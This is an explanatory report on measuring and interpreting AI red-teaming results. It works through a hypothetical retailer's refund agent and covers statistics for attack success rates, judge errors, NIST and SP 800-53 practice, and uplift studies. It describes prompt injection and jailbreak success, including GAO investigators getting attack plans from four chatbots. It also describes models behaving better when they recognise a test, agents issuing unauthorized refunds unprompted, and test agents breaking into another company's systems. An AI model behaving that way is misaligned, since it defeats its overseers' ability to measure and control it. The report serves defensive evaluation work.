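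Rerunning the same attacks on two generations of a model gives a better comparison. In Dziemian and colleagues' collection, 16% of the attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even this comparison probably makes the newer model look more resistant than it is, because the collection included attacks that participants had developed against the older model but none developed against the newer one.

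NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents built on leading US models. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. A company could use this comparison when choosing a model for an agent, but it would still need to know the rates in its own system.

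In May 2026 CAISI published a report on the capabilities and cost of a later DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, but it gave no hijacking or jailbreak rates. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models. FAR.AI tested the model's safeguards that same month and reported that attackers with little skill got past them 98% to 100% of the time in areas such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons.

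Much of the center's other work also concerns what models can do. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with weakened or missing safeguards (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Testing these versions is a sensible way to learn how much harm a model could do if its safeguards failed, but it can't show how easily the safeguards fail.

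The center, now called CAISSI, has continued in this direction. On November 24, 2026, it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a set of draft practices for measuring "uplift," the help an AI system gives people beyond what they could already do.

No comparable public rates for agent hijacking appear to exist for the models released in autumn 2026. If the retailer's developer offers one of these models, the retailer can't assume that either the 0.5% or the 8.5% rate applies to that model.

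Capability tests still matter to the retailer because attackers use AI too. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (The Straits Times, October 2026) described tests of GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download and modify. The security research firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks. NIST estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind leading US systems.

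Although breaking into a network is different from tricking a refund agent, the automated attacks that Nasr and colleagues used depend on a language model to write and revise the text, and capable models without effective safeguards are now free to download. An ordinary fraudster may soon be able to run an adaptive attack that took a team of researchers in 2025, so the retailer should probably give its testers the best attack tools available and allow them more attempts over time.

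## How attack results become numbers with stated uncertainty

Suppose the retailer's testers have held 300 of the 500 conversations they planned for e-mail attacks, and none has produced an unauthorized refund. The measured success rate is 0%, but the next attack might still succeed. The retailer therefore needs to know how high the true success rate could be after 300 failed attempts.

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* calls for test methods "with associated measures of uncertainty." In MS-2.13-001, NIST suggests building a measurement error model for each metric used before deployment, and documenting the metric's bias and variance. Variance is how much the result varies by chance, depending on which attempts happen to work. Bias is an error that consistently shifts the result in the same direction, such as a grading program that counts refusals as successes. A larger test reduces the variance but not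 the bias. NIST gives no formula for either, so the retailer has to take them from statistics.

### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attacks. The retailer counts each conversation as one attack, but other testers count messages, scenarios or attackers, and the choice can greatly change the rate. In Gray Swan's later competition, participants succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 but in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. If the retailer had ten testers, and one obtained three refunds while the others obtained none, the rate would be 1% of the 300 conversations but 10% of the testers. The rate per conversation is more useful for estimating losses to fraudsters who each try once, while the rate per tester better indicates the risk from a thief who keeps trying.

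Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the "attack" success rates in research on jailbreaks usually give the share of goals that attackers achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. A goal might be getting a model to explain how to set up a phishing website. Researchers can raise such a rate just by allowing more tries at each goal. If each try has a chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

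1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one refund. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, the attacker still has an almost 10% chance. A system with a low attack success rate per attempt can therefore be poorly protected against an attacker with a few hours and many e-mail addresses.

### What a clean run can prove

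The usual margin of error is no help with a clean run, because the textbook formula gives a margin of zero when nothing has succeeded. The testers can instead ask how likely a clean run would be at various true rates. If the true rate were 2%, all 300 attempts would fail only about 0.2% of the time. At 1%, they would all fail 4.9% of the time. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean run would be exactly 5% likely:

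1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

This is just under the retailer's 1% threshold, so the agent passes. With 298 clean attempts it would have failed. Dividing 3 by the number of clean attempts gives a quick approximation, known as the "rule of three."

The 0.99% is a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% chance of error on the upper side, the one that matters to the retailer. Many statistical programs report a two-sided interval by default, with 2.5% on each side, and its upper end would be 1.2%. The retailer's policy doesn't specify which to use, so the same clean run could pass or fail depending on the analyst's choice.

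One success in 300 attempts would raise the one-sided limit to about 1.6%. If the testers complete all 500 conversations, the agent can grant one refund and still pass, with a limit of about 0.95%. It would fail if it granted two.

The testers also need to decide in advance when they will stop. Suppose they pass the agent after 300 attempts if no attack has succeeded, and otherwise continue to 500 and pass it if only one has. An agent with a true attack success rate of exactly 1% would then have about a 7% chance of passing, above the retailer's intended maximum of 5%, because it has two chances to pass.

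Lower rates take far more testing to prove. If the retailer expected ten times as many attacks, it would need a rate below 0.1%, and showing that would take about 3,000 independent attempts with no successes. Keeping an attacker's chance of success in 100 independent tries below 1% would require a rate per attempt of about 0.01%, and proving that would take roughly 30,000 such attempts. Relying on a refund limit in ordinary code is probably cheaper than that much testing.

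### When attempts resemble one another

These limits assume that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. Testers tend to write a few basic attacks and vary them. Suppose the 300 conversations were 30 variants of each of 10 templates. One template might falsely claim that a manager has already approved the refund, with the names and amounts changed in each variant. An agent that resists one variant will probably resist the next, so later variants provide less information.

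Pollsters have the same problem when they interview several members of one household. They correct for it with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of interviews per household and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same household. For the retailer, m is 30 variants per template. If the correlation is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7, and the 300 attempts count as only 300 / 9.7, or about 31, effective attempts. With no successful attacks in 31 attempts, the upper limit is about 9%, so the agent that barely passed now fails by a wide margin.

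| Assumed correlation between variants | Effective attempts | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0.99% |
| 0.01 | 233 | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 0.3 | 31 | 9% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

The agent fails even with a correlation of 0.01. The 0.3 is an assumption that the testers can't check against this run, because when every attempt fails there are no differences between templates to measure. They could estimate it from an earlier test in which some attacks worked, or report the limit for several values, as in the table. The design effect is only a rough guide, because statisticians devised it for survey averages rather than for runs with no successes.

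Writing more variants would hardly help, because at a correlation of 0.3, ten templates give at most about 33 effective attempts, however many variants each has. The testers could reach the threshold with 97 templates and 30 variants of each, about 2,900 conversations, or with 300 different templates used once each. The second plan takes about a tenth as many conversations but needs 300 different ideas, and templates by the same author often share an idea.

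Correlation also affects how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts. Suppose the average success rate is 1%, but most templates almost never work and a few work often. Under the beta-binomial, a standard model for this situation, a thief who sends 100 variants of one template has only about a 9% chance of getting a refund if the correlation is 0.3. A thief who tries 100 unrelated templates has a 63% chance, because those attempts are independent. The retailer can't assume that thieves will stick to one template, so the higher figure is the safer one to plan with.

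*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applies models of this kind to ordinary benchmark tasks. It reports that, with five trials per task, its estimates of success over repeated tries closely follow a reference based on 80 trials. This could let red teams run far fewer trials. But the method works by estimating how success rates vary between tasks, and a test in which nothing succeeded would provide little information about that.

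### Correcting for an imperfect judge

The refund tests need almost no correction for grading mistakes because the payment system records every refund. The test for leaked customer records is harder to score because the agent might paraphrase an invented customer's address instead of copying it, and a simple text search would miss the paraphrase. Suppose the retailer has a language model read all 500 replies, and it flags 25 (5%).

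The retailer has checked this judge on replies that people had already labeled. The judge flags 90% of real leaks (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 97% of harmless replies (its specificity), so its false-alarm rate is 3%. The observed rate mixes leaks that the judge caught with false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

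(0.05 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) ≈ 2.3%

On this estimate, about 10 of the 25 flagged replies are real leaks and 15 are false alarms, and the judge missed about one other leak. False alarms outnumber real leaks because the judge wrongly flags a small share of the harmless replies, and there are far more of those than leaks. Even if the agent leaked nothing, the judge would still flag about 3% of replies.

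The correction is only as accurate as the figures used in it. The estimated leak rate would be zero if the judge's specificity were 95%, and 4.5% if it were 99%. A retailer that measured specificity on 100 harmless replies and saw three false alarms could not rule out either value, because the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate would run from about 0.6% to 8.5%. With only 25 flagged replies, it would be simpler for someone to read them all, along with a random sample of the replies the judge passed. *Best Practice* (2026) likewise recommends checking automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. The guide is from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

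The retailer's invented judge is about as accurate as some that researchers use. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated judges from published research on the same 1,040 model responses. One of the researchers had labeled 48 of these, or 4.6%, as successful attacks. One judge, which counts any response without a refusal phrase as a success, caught 41 of the 48 and wrongly counted 27 others, giving a success rate of 6.5%.

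OpenAI's moderation tool gave a rate of 5.6%, which is closer to the human figure. But it missed 35 of the 48 successes the researcher had identified and counted 45 responses the researcher had not, so its errors largely canceled out in the total. An organization that compared only the totals would have chosen the worse judge. Many of the false alarms were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The labels come from one person, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point rather than the truth, but a refusal to discuss bombs is easy to label correctly.

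### Why rates from different studies often can't be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a company often can't identify the safest model by picking the one with the lowest published attack success rate. The rates may describe different things, or they may be poor measurements of the same thing.

Comparing attack success rates based on different numbers of attempts is like comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. One jailbreak study reported that its own method succeeded 89% of the time and an established method 31%. But for each forbidden request, the researchers took 392 responses using their own method, had a program select the most promising one, and counted the request as a success if that response broke the rules. They took only one response using the established method. Even a request with a 1% chance of success per response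 would produce at least one success in 392 tries about 98% of the time. The new method may still be better, but this comparison can't establish that.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition can achieve without a jailbreak. In an earlier large study, a version of Llama 2, one of the most resistant models, had complied with 31% of a set of forbidden requests on a single try. Chouldechova's team sent the same plain requests 50 times each, with the model's randomness turned up, and got at least one success for 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier study had scored 88%, but the two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. Even so, anyone who sells a sophisticated attack tool should have to show that it works better than sending the plain request 50 times.

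A high success rate can also be poor evidence about safety because of the requests tested. That earlier study included requests such as tips for using adult dating apps, which few people would call a breach of policy. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the study's ten requests about political activities.

A judge may make different mistakes on different models, so using the same judge for every model doesn't solve the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rate is 46% for the system where most of the judge's errors are missed successes, and 60% for the one where most are false alarms.

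Wan and colleagues found that two judges ranked the same pair of Llama models in opposite orders. By the human labels, the models were about equally vulnerable to an attack, at 4.2% for the older model and 5.0% for the newer one. One judge scored them at 4.4% and 1.9%, so a researcher using it might have called the newer model safer. OpenAI's moderation tool scored them at 3.5% and 7.7%, which might have led a researcher to call the newer model more dangerous. The first judge missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on the newer model, mostly answers to requests for misinformation such as fake news. The moderation tool wrongly flagged 34 of the newer model's responses, nearly all of them refusals.

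The reported success rate also depends on the scoring rule. When a judge rated the responses from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Readers can allow for this only if the researchers explain what they counted, and many don't. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harmfulness and only five developed their own.

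The retailer will mostly compare its agent with earlier versions, which is easier because it can use the same attacks, the same number of tries and the same definition of a forbidden refund. For the leaked-records test, it should recheck the judge whenever the agent's model changes, because a new model may write longer or vaguer replies that the judge grades less accurately.

### What NIST published in 2026

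NIST addressed some of these problems in two publications on benchmarks. The draft of AI 800-2, released on January 30, contains voluntary practices for choosing and running automated benchmarks and for analyzing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Comments closed on March 31, and the international network's guide still cited the draft in July.

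According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the NIST draft separates two sources of variation, the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of test items. It recommends that evaluators qualify their claims and consider publishing results for each item as well as totals. The Princeton researchers wanted it to also recommend running each task several times and reporting how severe the worst failures were. An average counts a $20 refund and a $4,000 refund as the same failure. In a customer-service benchmark they studied, incorrect charges or refunds were the most common violation for every model, so the retailer's agent may lose money even when nobody is attacking it.

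The other publication, AI 800-3, came out in February. NIST's *New Report* explains that it distinguishes "benchmark accuracy," a model's performance on one fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy," its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The two estimates may be nearly the same, but the uncertainty for generalized accuracy is larger because the evaluator may have happened to choose unusually easy or hard questions. The retailer faces the same choice between measures. Running 30 variants of each of its ten templates may be enough to learn how its agent handles those templates, but if it wants to know about attacks of that general kind, it has a sample of only ten templates.

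For the wider question, NIST demonstrates a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates how much results vary between questions and how much they vary when a model answers the same question again. In its example, the tested models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging logical arguments. On the table problems, their repeated answers to the same question were more consistent, but their accuracy varied more between questions. A red team could use the same breakdown for attack templates. If an agent fails against one template nearly every time, engineers can look for the weakness behind it. An agent that occasionally fails against every template is harder to repair.

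These methods need care in a red-team exercise, because adaptive attacks are neither independent nor a random sample. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves red-team testing out of its guide altogether. NIST said in January that CAISI expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation. Until those exist, the retailer can at least follow the advice about qualified claims. Its report on the 300 conversations might read:

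> Testers who had seen the agent's instructions held 300 conversations based on 10 templates and obtained no unauthorized refunds. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the attack success rate is 0.99% if the conversations were independent, and about 9% if outcomes within a template had a correlation of 0.3.

The agent passes only if the variants were unrelated, which nobody who wrote them would believe. The retailer has therefore not yet shown that its agent meets the threshold.

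### Why a test rate isn't the probability of an attack

NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. An attack success rate is only part of that probability, because it doesn't measure how many attackers will try.

The rate measured in testing also may not apply to attacks by real thieves. NIST says accuracy measurements should use test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. The retailer can meet that standard for ordinary customers by drawing a random sample of last month's e-mail. It can't sample future attacks, so the mix of attacks in the test depends on what the testers thought of and how they divided their time.

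The mix of templates that attackers use can matter more than the success rate measured in a test. Suppose a later test divides its attempts equally among ten templates, and one template works 5% of the time while the other nine never work. The overall success rate is 0.5%. The retailer expects about 2,000 fraud attempts a month and an average refund of $50, so at that rate it would lose $500 a month, half of what the finance director will accept. With the same agent, the monthly loss would be $5,000 if the working template spread online and every thief used it, but $50 if only one attempt in a hundred used it.

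A confidence limit accounts for chance variation in the test, but it assumes that real attacks resemble the test attacks. If they don't, a larger test of the same kind would produce a narrower interval around the wrong number. NIST lists as an open question in measurement science whether AI evaluations generalize to real-world settings.

The retailer has to estimate the number and type of real attacks from other evidence, such as the incident reports it consults under MAP 5.1. After launch, it can also count attacks in its own logs. NIST lists the number of unauthorized access attempts as an example of a security metric in MS-2.7-004. The log counts will be too low, because a thief who deceived the agent looks much like a legitimate customer until someone checks the refund against the order.

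## What a red-team result shows about a security program

Suppose the retailer's testers start again with 500 unrelated attacks by e-mail and obtain no unauthorized refunds. The 95% upper limit on the attack success rate would be about 0.6%, and the agent would meet the retailer's threshold for e-mail attacks. If the managers then told an insurer that their AI security program works, they would be making a much larger claim, because the program also includes staff, suppliers, records and procedures, most of which the testers did not test.

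### From the policy to the conclusion

To reach a conclusion about a policy, the managers take a claim in it, name the control that should make the claim true, test the control, record the result and decide what it means. They can make a mistake at any step.

The first is in matching the control to the claim. Even a perfect filter on incoming e-mail wouldn't ensure that the retailer's refund rule holds, because an attacker can also attack through a delivery note.

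A test can also miss the control it is meant to test. Suppose the mail system has an old rule that sends anyone who has written more than 50 times to a human clerk. If the testers send all 500 attacks from one address, the record will show 500 failed attacks, even though the agent answered only the first 50 messages and a clerk answered the rest.

Scoring adds its own errors, as with the unreliable judge of leaked records. Managers can also overstate a correct result. "The agent resisted 500 e-mail attacks in March" becomes "the agent resists attacks" in a summary and "our AI is secure" in a board presentation. Each restatement leaves out conditions that the testers had good reason to include.

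Even sound reasoning depends on the claim it starts from. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023) lists NIST's suggested actions under Measure, which include finding tests to show whether a system is "fit for purpose and functioning as claimed." The refund agent could function as claimed and still be unfit for its purpose if, for example, most of the retailer's fraud came from dishonest employees, whom the claim excludes.

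### Design and operation

Auditors judge a control's design and its operating effectiveness. The design is effective if the control would achieve its objective when operated as intended. The control has operating effectiveness if it worked that way throughout the period under review. Many software companies give their customers a SOC 2 report, which comes in two types. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers how the controls operated over a period, usually several months.

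The retailer's filter could fail because of its design or its operation. It doesn't scan delivery notes, which is a flaw in the design of the retailer's protections. If an engineer switched it off one weekend because it was delaying replies, that would be an operational failure.

Testers can't tell from a successful attack alone which kind of failure occurred, so they should check the filter's log afterward. If the filter read the message and let it through, the retailer needs a better filter or a second control. If the filter wasn't running, buying a better one won't help, and the retailer needs to find out how someone could switch it off without anybody noticing.

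Red teaming is fairly weak evidence that a control keeps operating over time. Two weeks of attacks in March can't show whether engineers switch a filter off during the December rush. An auditor would more likely pick 25 days of the year at random and check the logs for each. If the filter had been off on one day in ten, the chance that the sample included none of those days would be only about 7%.

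NIST (2022) published the current edition of SP 800-53A, its guide to assessing the controls in the SP 800-53 catalog, in January 2022. The guide's procedures help an assessor verify that controls are in place, meet their stated objectives and "achieve the desired security and privacy outcomes," according to NIST's announcement. Assessors can use three methods, called examine, interview and test. Examining means reviewing or observing something, such as a policy or a system's settings. Interviewing means questioning the people involved. Testing means exercising a safeguard or an activity under specified conditions and comparing the actual result with the expected one.

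Online notes on the guide, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, list what an assessor can apply these methods to: documents, technical safeguards, people, and activities such as monitoring network traffic or exercising a contingency plan. According to NIST, the assessor also sets the depth of each action, meaning how rigorous and detailed it will be, and its coverage, meaning how broad it will be. Reading one filter setting and reading a year of logs both count as examining, but they differ greatly in depth and coverage.

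Red teaming is a form of testing, so an organization that relies on it alone uses only one of the three methods. The other two make up for some of its weaknesses. For example, an engineer may mention in an interview that a filter skips attachments, which a tester might need a week to discover. But the engineer may be wrong, and a test would settle the question in minutes.

### Successes and failures

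One successful attack disproves a claim that something cannot happen. If the retailer states that the agent's refunds never exceed the daily cap, a single day above the cap disproves that. But the retailer's main claim is that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, and one success in 500 attempts doesn't disprove it.

Failed attacks support only a limited claim, and SP 800-53's control for penetration testing, CA-8, is a good model for wording it. *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, a page from the cybersecurity research group Center for Threat-Informed Defense, explains that penetration testing can determine how well a system resists adversaries "within specified constraints," which include time, resources and skills. The retailer could write that three testers with two weeks, ordinary e-mail accounts and public attack tools obtained no refunds from this version of the agent. An insurer who read that could ask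 whether real thieves have more time or better tools. The claim doesn't cover attacks the testers never tried, whether or not a catalogue lists them, and the statistical limits also apply.

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, covertly tested whether Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT would help plan an attack, either with explosives or on the electrical grid. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that all four platforms put up some resistance, such as refusing requests or suspending accounts, but that investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours.

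GAO ran only one test on each platform, but that was enough to disprove any claim that nobody can get past the safeguards. GAO's Kevin Walsh concluded that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them," as quoted in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The evidence supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would succeed or which platform is safest. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons.

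A successful attack on one control doesn't mean the whole program failed. If a tester tricks a retailer's AI refund agent into making a payment and a clerk reverses it within an hour, the agent's instructions failed but the retailer lost nothing. The retailer should record both facts, because a clerk may not catch the next payment.

### Which parts of a program an attack can test

Red-team attacks provide good evidence about safeguards that act directly on an attacker, but much less about the parts of a security program that consist of records, knowledge or responsibility.

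| Part of the program | What an attack can show | Other evidence the retailer needs |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail filter | Whether particular attacks get past it | Logs showing that it ran all year |
| Refund tool's permissions | Whether the tool carries out a forbidden request | A review of its code and settings |
| Detection | Whether anyone notices an attack, and how quickly | Past alerts, including false alarms |
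| Response | How long the staff on duty take to stop the agent | Interviews with the other shifts |
| Staff training | How a few people acted on one day | Training records and short tests for everyone |
| AI inventory | An unlisted system, if the testers happen to find one | A search of purchases, cloud accounts and network traffic |
| Accountability | Very little | Signed decisions, and what followed earlier incidents |

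A red team learns only whether its own attacks set off alerts. The retailer needs its ordinary records to learn how many honest customers set them off too. Monitoring software that flags every refund would catch every attack, but it would also produce so many false alarms that staff would stop reading them.

A red-team result can be similarly ambiguous about training. Suppose a clerk ignores a suspicious refund during a test. The clerk may never have had the training, may have forgotten it, or may have followed it correctly because the course told clerks to trust the agent. The retailer can find out which explanation is right in about an hour by talking to the clerk and looking at the course materials.

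### Testing the organization as well as the model

Control CA-8(2) of SP 800-53 treats red-team exercises as an extension of penetration testing. According to myctrl.tools' *CA-8(2) Red Team Exercises*, the exercises also examine an organization's "capability to implement effective cyber defenses," and the attacks may deceive people as well as use technology. An older edition of SP 800-53, reproduced on STIG Viewer's *CA-8 (1) Independent Penetration Agent Or Team* page, adds that penetration tests may take place largely in a laboratory, while red-team exercises reflect real-world conditions.

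Most of the AI red-teaming studies described so far are closer to laboratory tests. Researchers attacked a model or an agent in a simulation, with no security staff trying to stop them. The success rates are useful for choosing a model or a filter, but an exercise under CA-8(2) would also produce a timeline.

Suppose the retailer's testers obtain their first unauthorized refund at 9:10. An alert appears at 9:55, an engineer reads it at 10:20, and a manager with the authority to switch off the agent does so at 11:40. A thief who could obtain 20 refunds an hour at an average of $50 would have taken $2,500 by then, unless the daily cap stopped the payments first. The finance director accepts losses of only $1,000 a month. Attacking the model alone would not have revealed that most of the delay came after the engineer read the alert. The cheapest improvement may therefore be to let the engineer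 switch off the agent.

This is still one exercise, and the staff might be much slower on a Saturday night. Under CA-8(2), the organization also chooses the exercises, and it could choose an easy one.

Federal agencies have begun to apply the same thinking to AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices. They are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also suit companies that deploy them. One practice is to prepare staff to respond to incidents, and another is to validate the systems that monitor agents. A monitor that has never raised an alert may be broken or may have had nothing to report, and staging a harmless incident is a simple way to find out which. The practices also include drills and independent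 external auditors, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026).

The agencies wrote these practices for what they call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions, such as unauthorized financial transactions, that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. A refund that results from prompt injection isn't a control incident, because an attacker instructed the agent. But a refund agent might also start issuing refunds without being told to, perhaps because they end conversations quickly. A red team that only sends hostile messages would probably miss this. The retailer is more likely to find it by watching how the agent treats ordinary customers.

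### The charge of security theater

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red teaming as a cure for every AI risk comes close to security theater, which makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They examined six exercises on systems including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, surveyed the research literature, and read public comments to NIST. They found no agreement on what red teaming covers, how to carry it out or how to judge the results.

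The organizations published specific examples of harmful behavior in only three of the six cases. Testers with limited time sometimes kept attacking the same kind of weakness because it was easy, so harder kinds could go untested. A company could therefore truthfully report hundreds of successful attacks and the repairs that followed without having examined its most serious risk.

The six cases came from public reports, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that companies may do more in private and that private red teaming can be valuable. They object mainly to its use as public reassurance. I think they are right, because an outsider who hears only that a company "red-teamed" its chatbot learns almost nothing.

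Their remedy is a list of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise. The retailer has already answered many of them in its plan, such as which version of the system the testers will attack, what level of risk is acceptable and what resources the testers have. It still has to answer others, such as who will see the report and who is in charge of the repairs.

Feffer and colleagues also cite Wood and Duggan, who warned that treating a red-team exercise as an audit could make people share less about vulnerabilities. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use red teaming as evidence. If the product manager's bonus depends on a clean result, they have a reason to keep quiet about the delivery notes. This is another reason to separate exploration from measurement, and the retailer should not penalize anyone for what exploration finds.

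### Neglect of the wider system

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, by Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, criticizes the narrow focus on flaws in models and proposes testing at two levels. Micro-level red teaming covers the model, and macro-level red teaming covers seven stages in a system's life, from inception to retirement.

At the inception stage, the red team would ask whether the project needs AI at all, which could be the most valuable question in the exercise for the retailer. Perhaps a language model should only talk to customers, while an ordinary program decides on refunds. Testers who receive a finished agent and a list of attacks are unlikely to suggest that design, and the retailer has already paid for the agent by then.

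The criticism is fair for most public competitions and benchmarks, but less so for exercises like Microsoft's, which also found weaknesses in the software around the model. CA-8(2) also covers whole organizations. However, results under the broader definition are harder to check. A tester can prove that a refund went through, but a team that questions the business case produces an argument, which managers can reject without running any test. An organization should probably do both kinds of testing but report them separately, so that nobody mistakes a discussion of the business case for evidence that the agent resists attacks.

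### Models that recognize a test

In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. A language model can show a similar pattern without anyone programming it to. Researchers and developers have found that some models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and that some behave better when they do. A low attack success rate might therefore be poor evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use.

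Test recognition can also make an agent look less secure than it is. An agent that treats an order as fictional might issue a refund that it would refuse to give a real customer. Test recognition therefore weakens the evidence from successful attacks as well as failed ones, unless the testers carry out the attack on the live system.

The retailer's test copy could be easy to recognize as a test if, for example, all the buyers have names like "Test Customer 14" and own the same $10 mug. The testers can reduce this problem by basing invented orders on real ones with the personal details changed, and by trying a few attacks on the live agent from accounts they control.

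They can also compare the agent's routine behavior in the two settings. If it looks up the order before 99% of refunds in the test copy but only 90% in live use, the test results probably don't carry over. A close match is some evidence that they do, but the agent might still behave differently only when attacked. The cap in the payment service is less of a concern because it is ordinary code that treats every request alike.

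### What uplift studies add

Getting past a chatbot's safeguards shows that a user can obtain forbidden material, but not how much the material helps. Researchers measure this help, called uplift, in separate studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

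In a harmless hypothetical example, red teamers get a chatbot to explain how to pick a common lock in 9 out of 10 attempts, although its developer has forbidden this. Researchers then give 100 people an hour with the lock and an ordinary internet connection, and another 100 people the same plus the chatbot. If 40 people in the first group open the lock and 43 in the second, the measured uplift is three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The safeguard is weak, but its failure appears to add little to what people can already do. A safeguard that fails once in 100 attempts would be more worrying if the information it protects raised people's success rate from 5% to 60%.

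*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends a third condition, in which the AI works alone. This helps separate real collaboration from cases where a person just passes on the model's answer. It matters for tasks a model could complete by itself, such as writing a fraudulent e-mail.

GAO's tests had no comparison group. The investigators drew on outside sources and their own experience as well as the chatbots' answers, and OpenAI asked where the details in the plans had come from. GAO concluded that the plans were largely viable and showed that investigators could get past the safeguards. But without a similar team using a search engine instead, nobody can say how much the chatbots added to the plans.

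Uplift results also go out of date. In a 2025 laboratory trial run by Active Site, access to language models did not significantly improve novices' performance. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models had often given incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. A new trial might therefore find a larger effect, although novices may still be unable to carry out the better advice.

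NIST's draft on measuring uplift, SP 2400-801, is open for comment until February 22, 2027. The retailer has little need for an uplift study because a thief who tricks the refund agent gets money directly. The outside developer has more reason to run one, since its model can answer questions on almost any subject.

### Evidence about the framework itself

In version 1.0 of the AI RMF, NIST promised to work with the AI community on metrics and methods for evaluating the framework's effectiveness, including ways to measure "bottom-line improvements in the trustworthiness of AI systems," and to share the results widely. It also encouraged organizations to check periodically whether the framework had improved their ability to manage AI risks. The benefits NIST expected were mostly better processes, such as clearer decisions about whether to deploy a system, and an organization could achieve many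 of those without having fewer failures.

No well-known study appears to link adoption of the framework to fewer failures, and such a study would be difficult. The framework has no pass mark, so researchers would first have to decide which companies had adopted it. Careful companies may be more likely to adopt it and would probably have had fewer failures anyway. Failure counts could also mislead. A company that starts monitoring its systems under the framework's Measure function may record 12 incidents in a year, up from three the year before, and could look less safe only because it is detecting more of them.

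*A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards* (Lane, 2026), a NIST-published report, addresses the related problem of evaluating the development of AI standards. To test the framework, a large company could introduce its practices in some divisions before others, choosing the order at random, and have the same outside red team attack systems in all of them before and after. This would avoid comparing careful companies with careless ones, and the count of successful attacks wouldn't depend on how well each division monitors itself. The test would measure resistance to attack rather than real losses, but it would be better evidence than the number of companies that say they use the framework.

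## Who does the testing and how the tests are kept safe

The retailer could have its own engineers attack the refund agent, hire a security firm, or pay members of the public for each flaw they report. These testers would see different amounts of the system and have different reasons to report or play down what they found. Their tests could also do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

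### What the framework says about independence

Under MEASURE 1.3, an organization's regular assessments involve internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers "and/or independent assessors." The retailer could therefore use an engineer from its warehouse software team without hiring an outside assessor. It would also consult users, specialists and affected communities, but only as far as its own risk tolerance required. NIST says independent review can make testing more effective and reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest.

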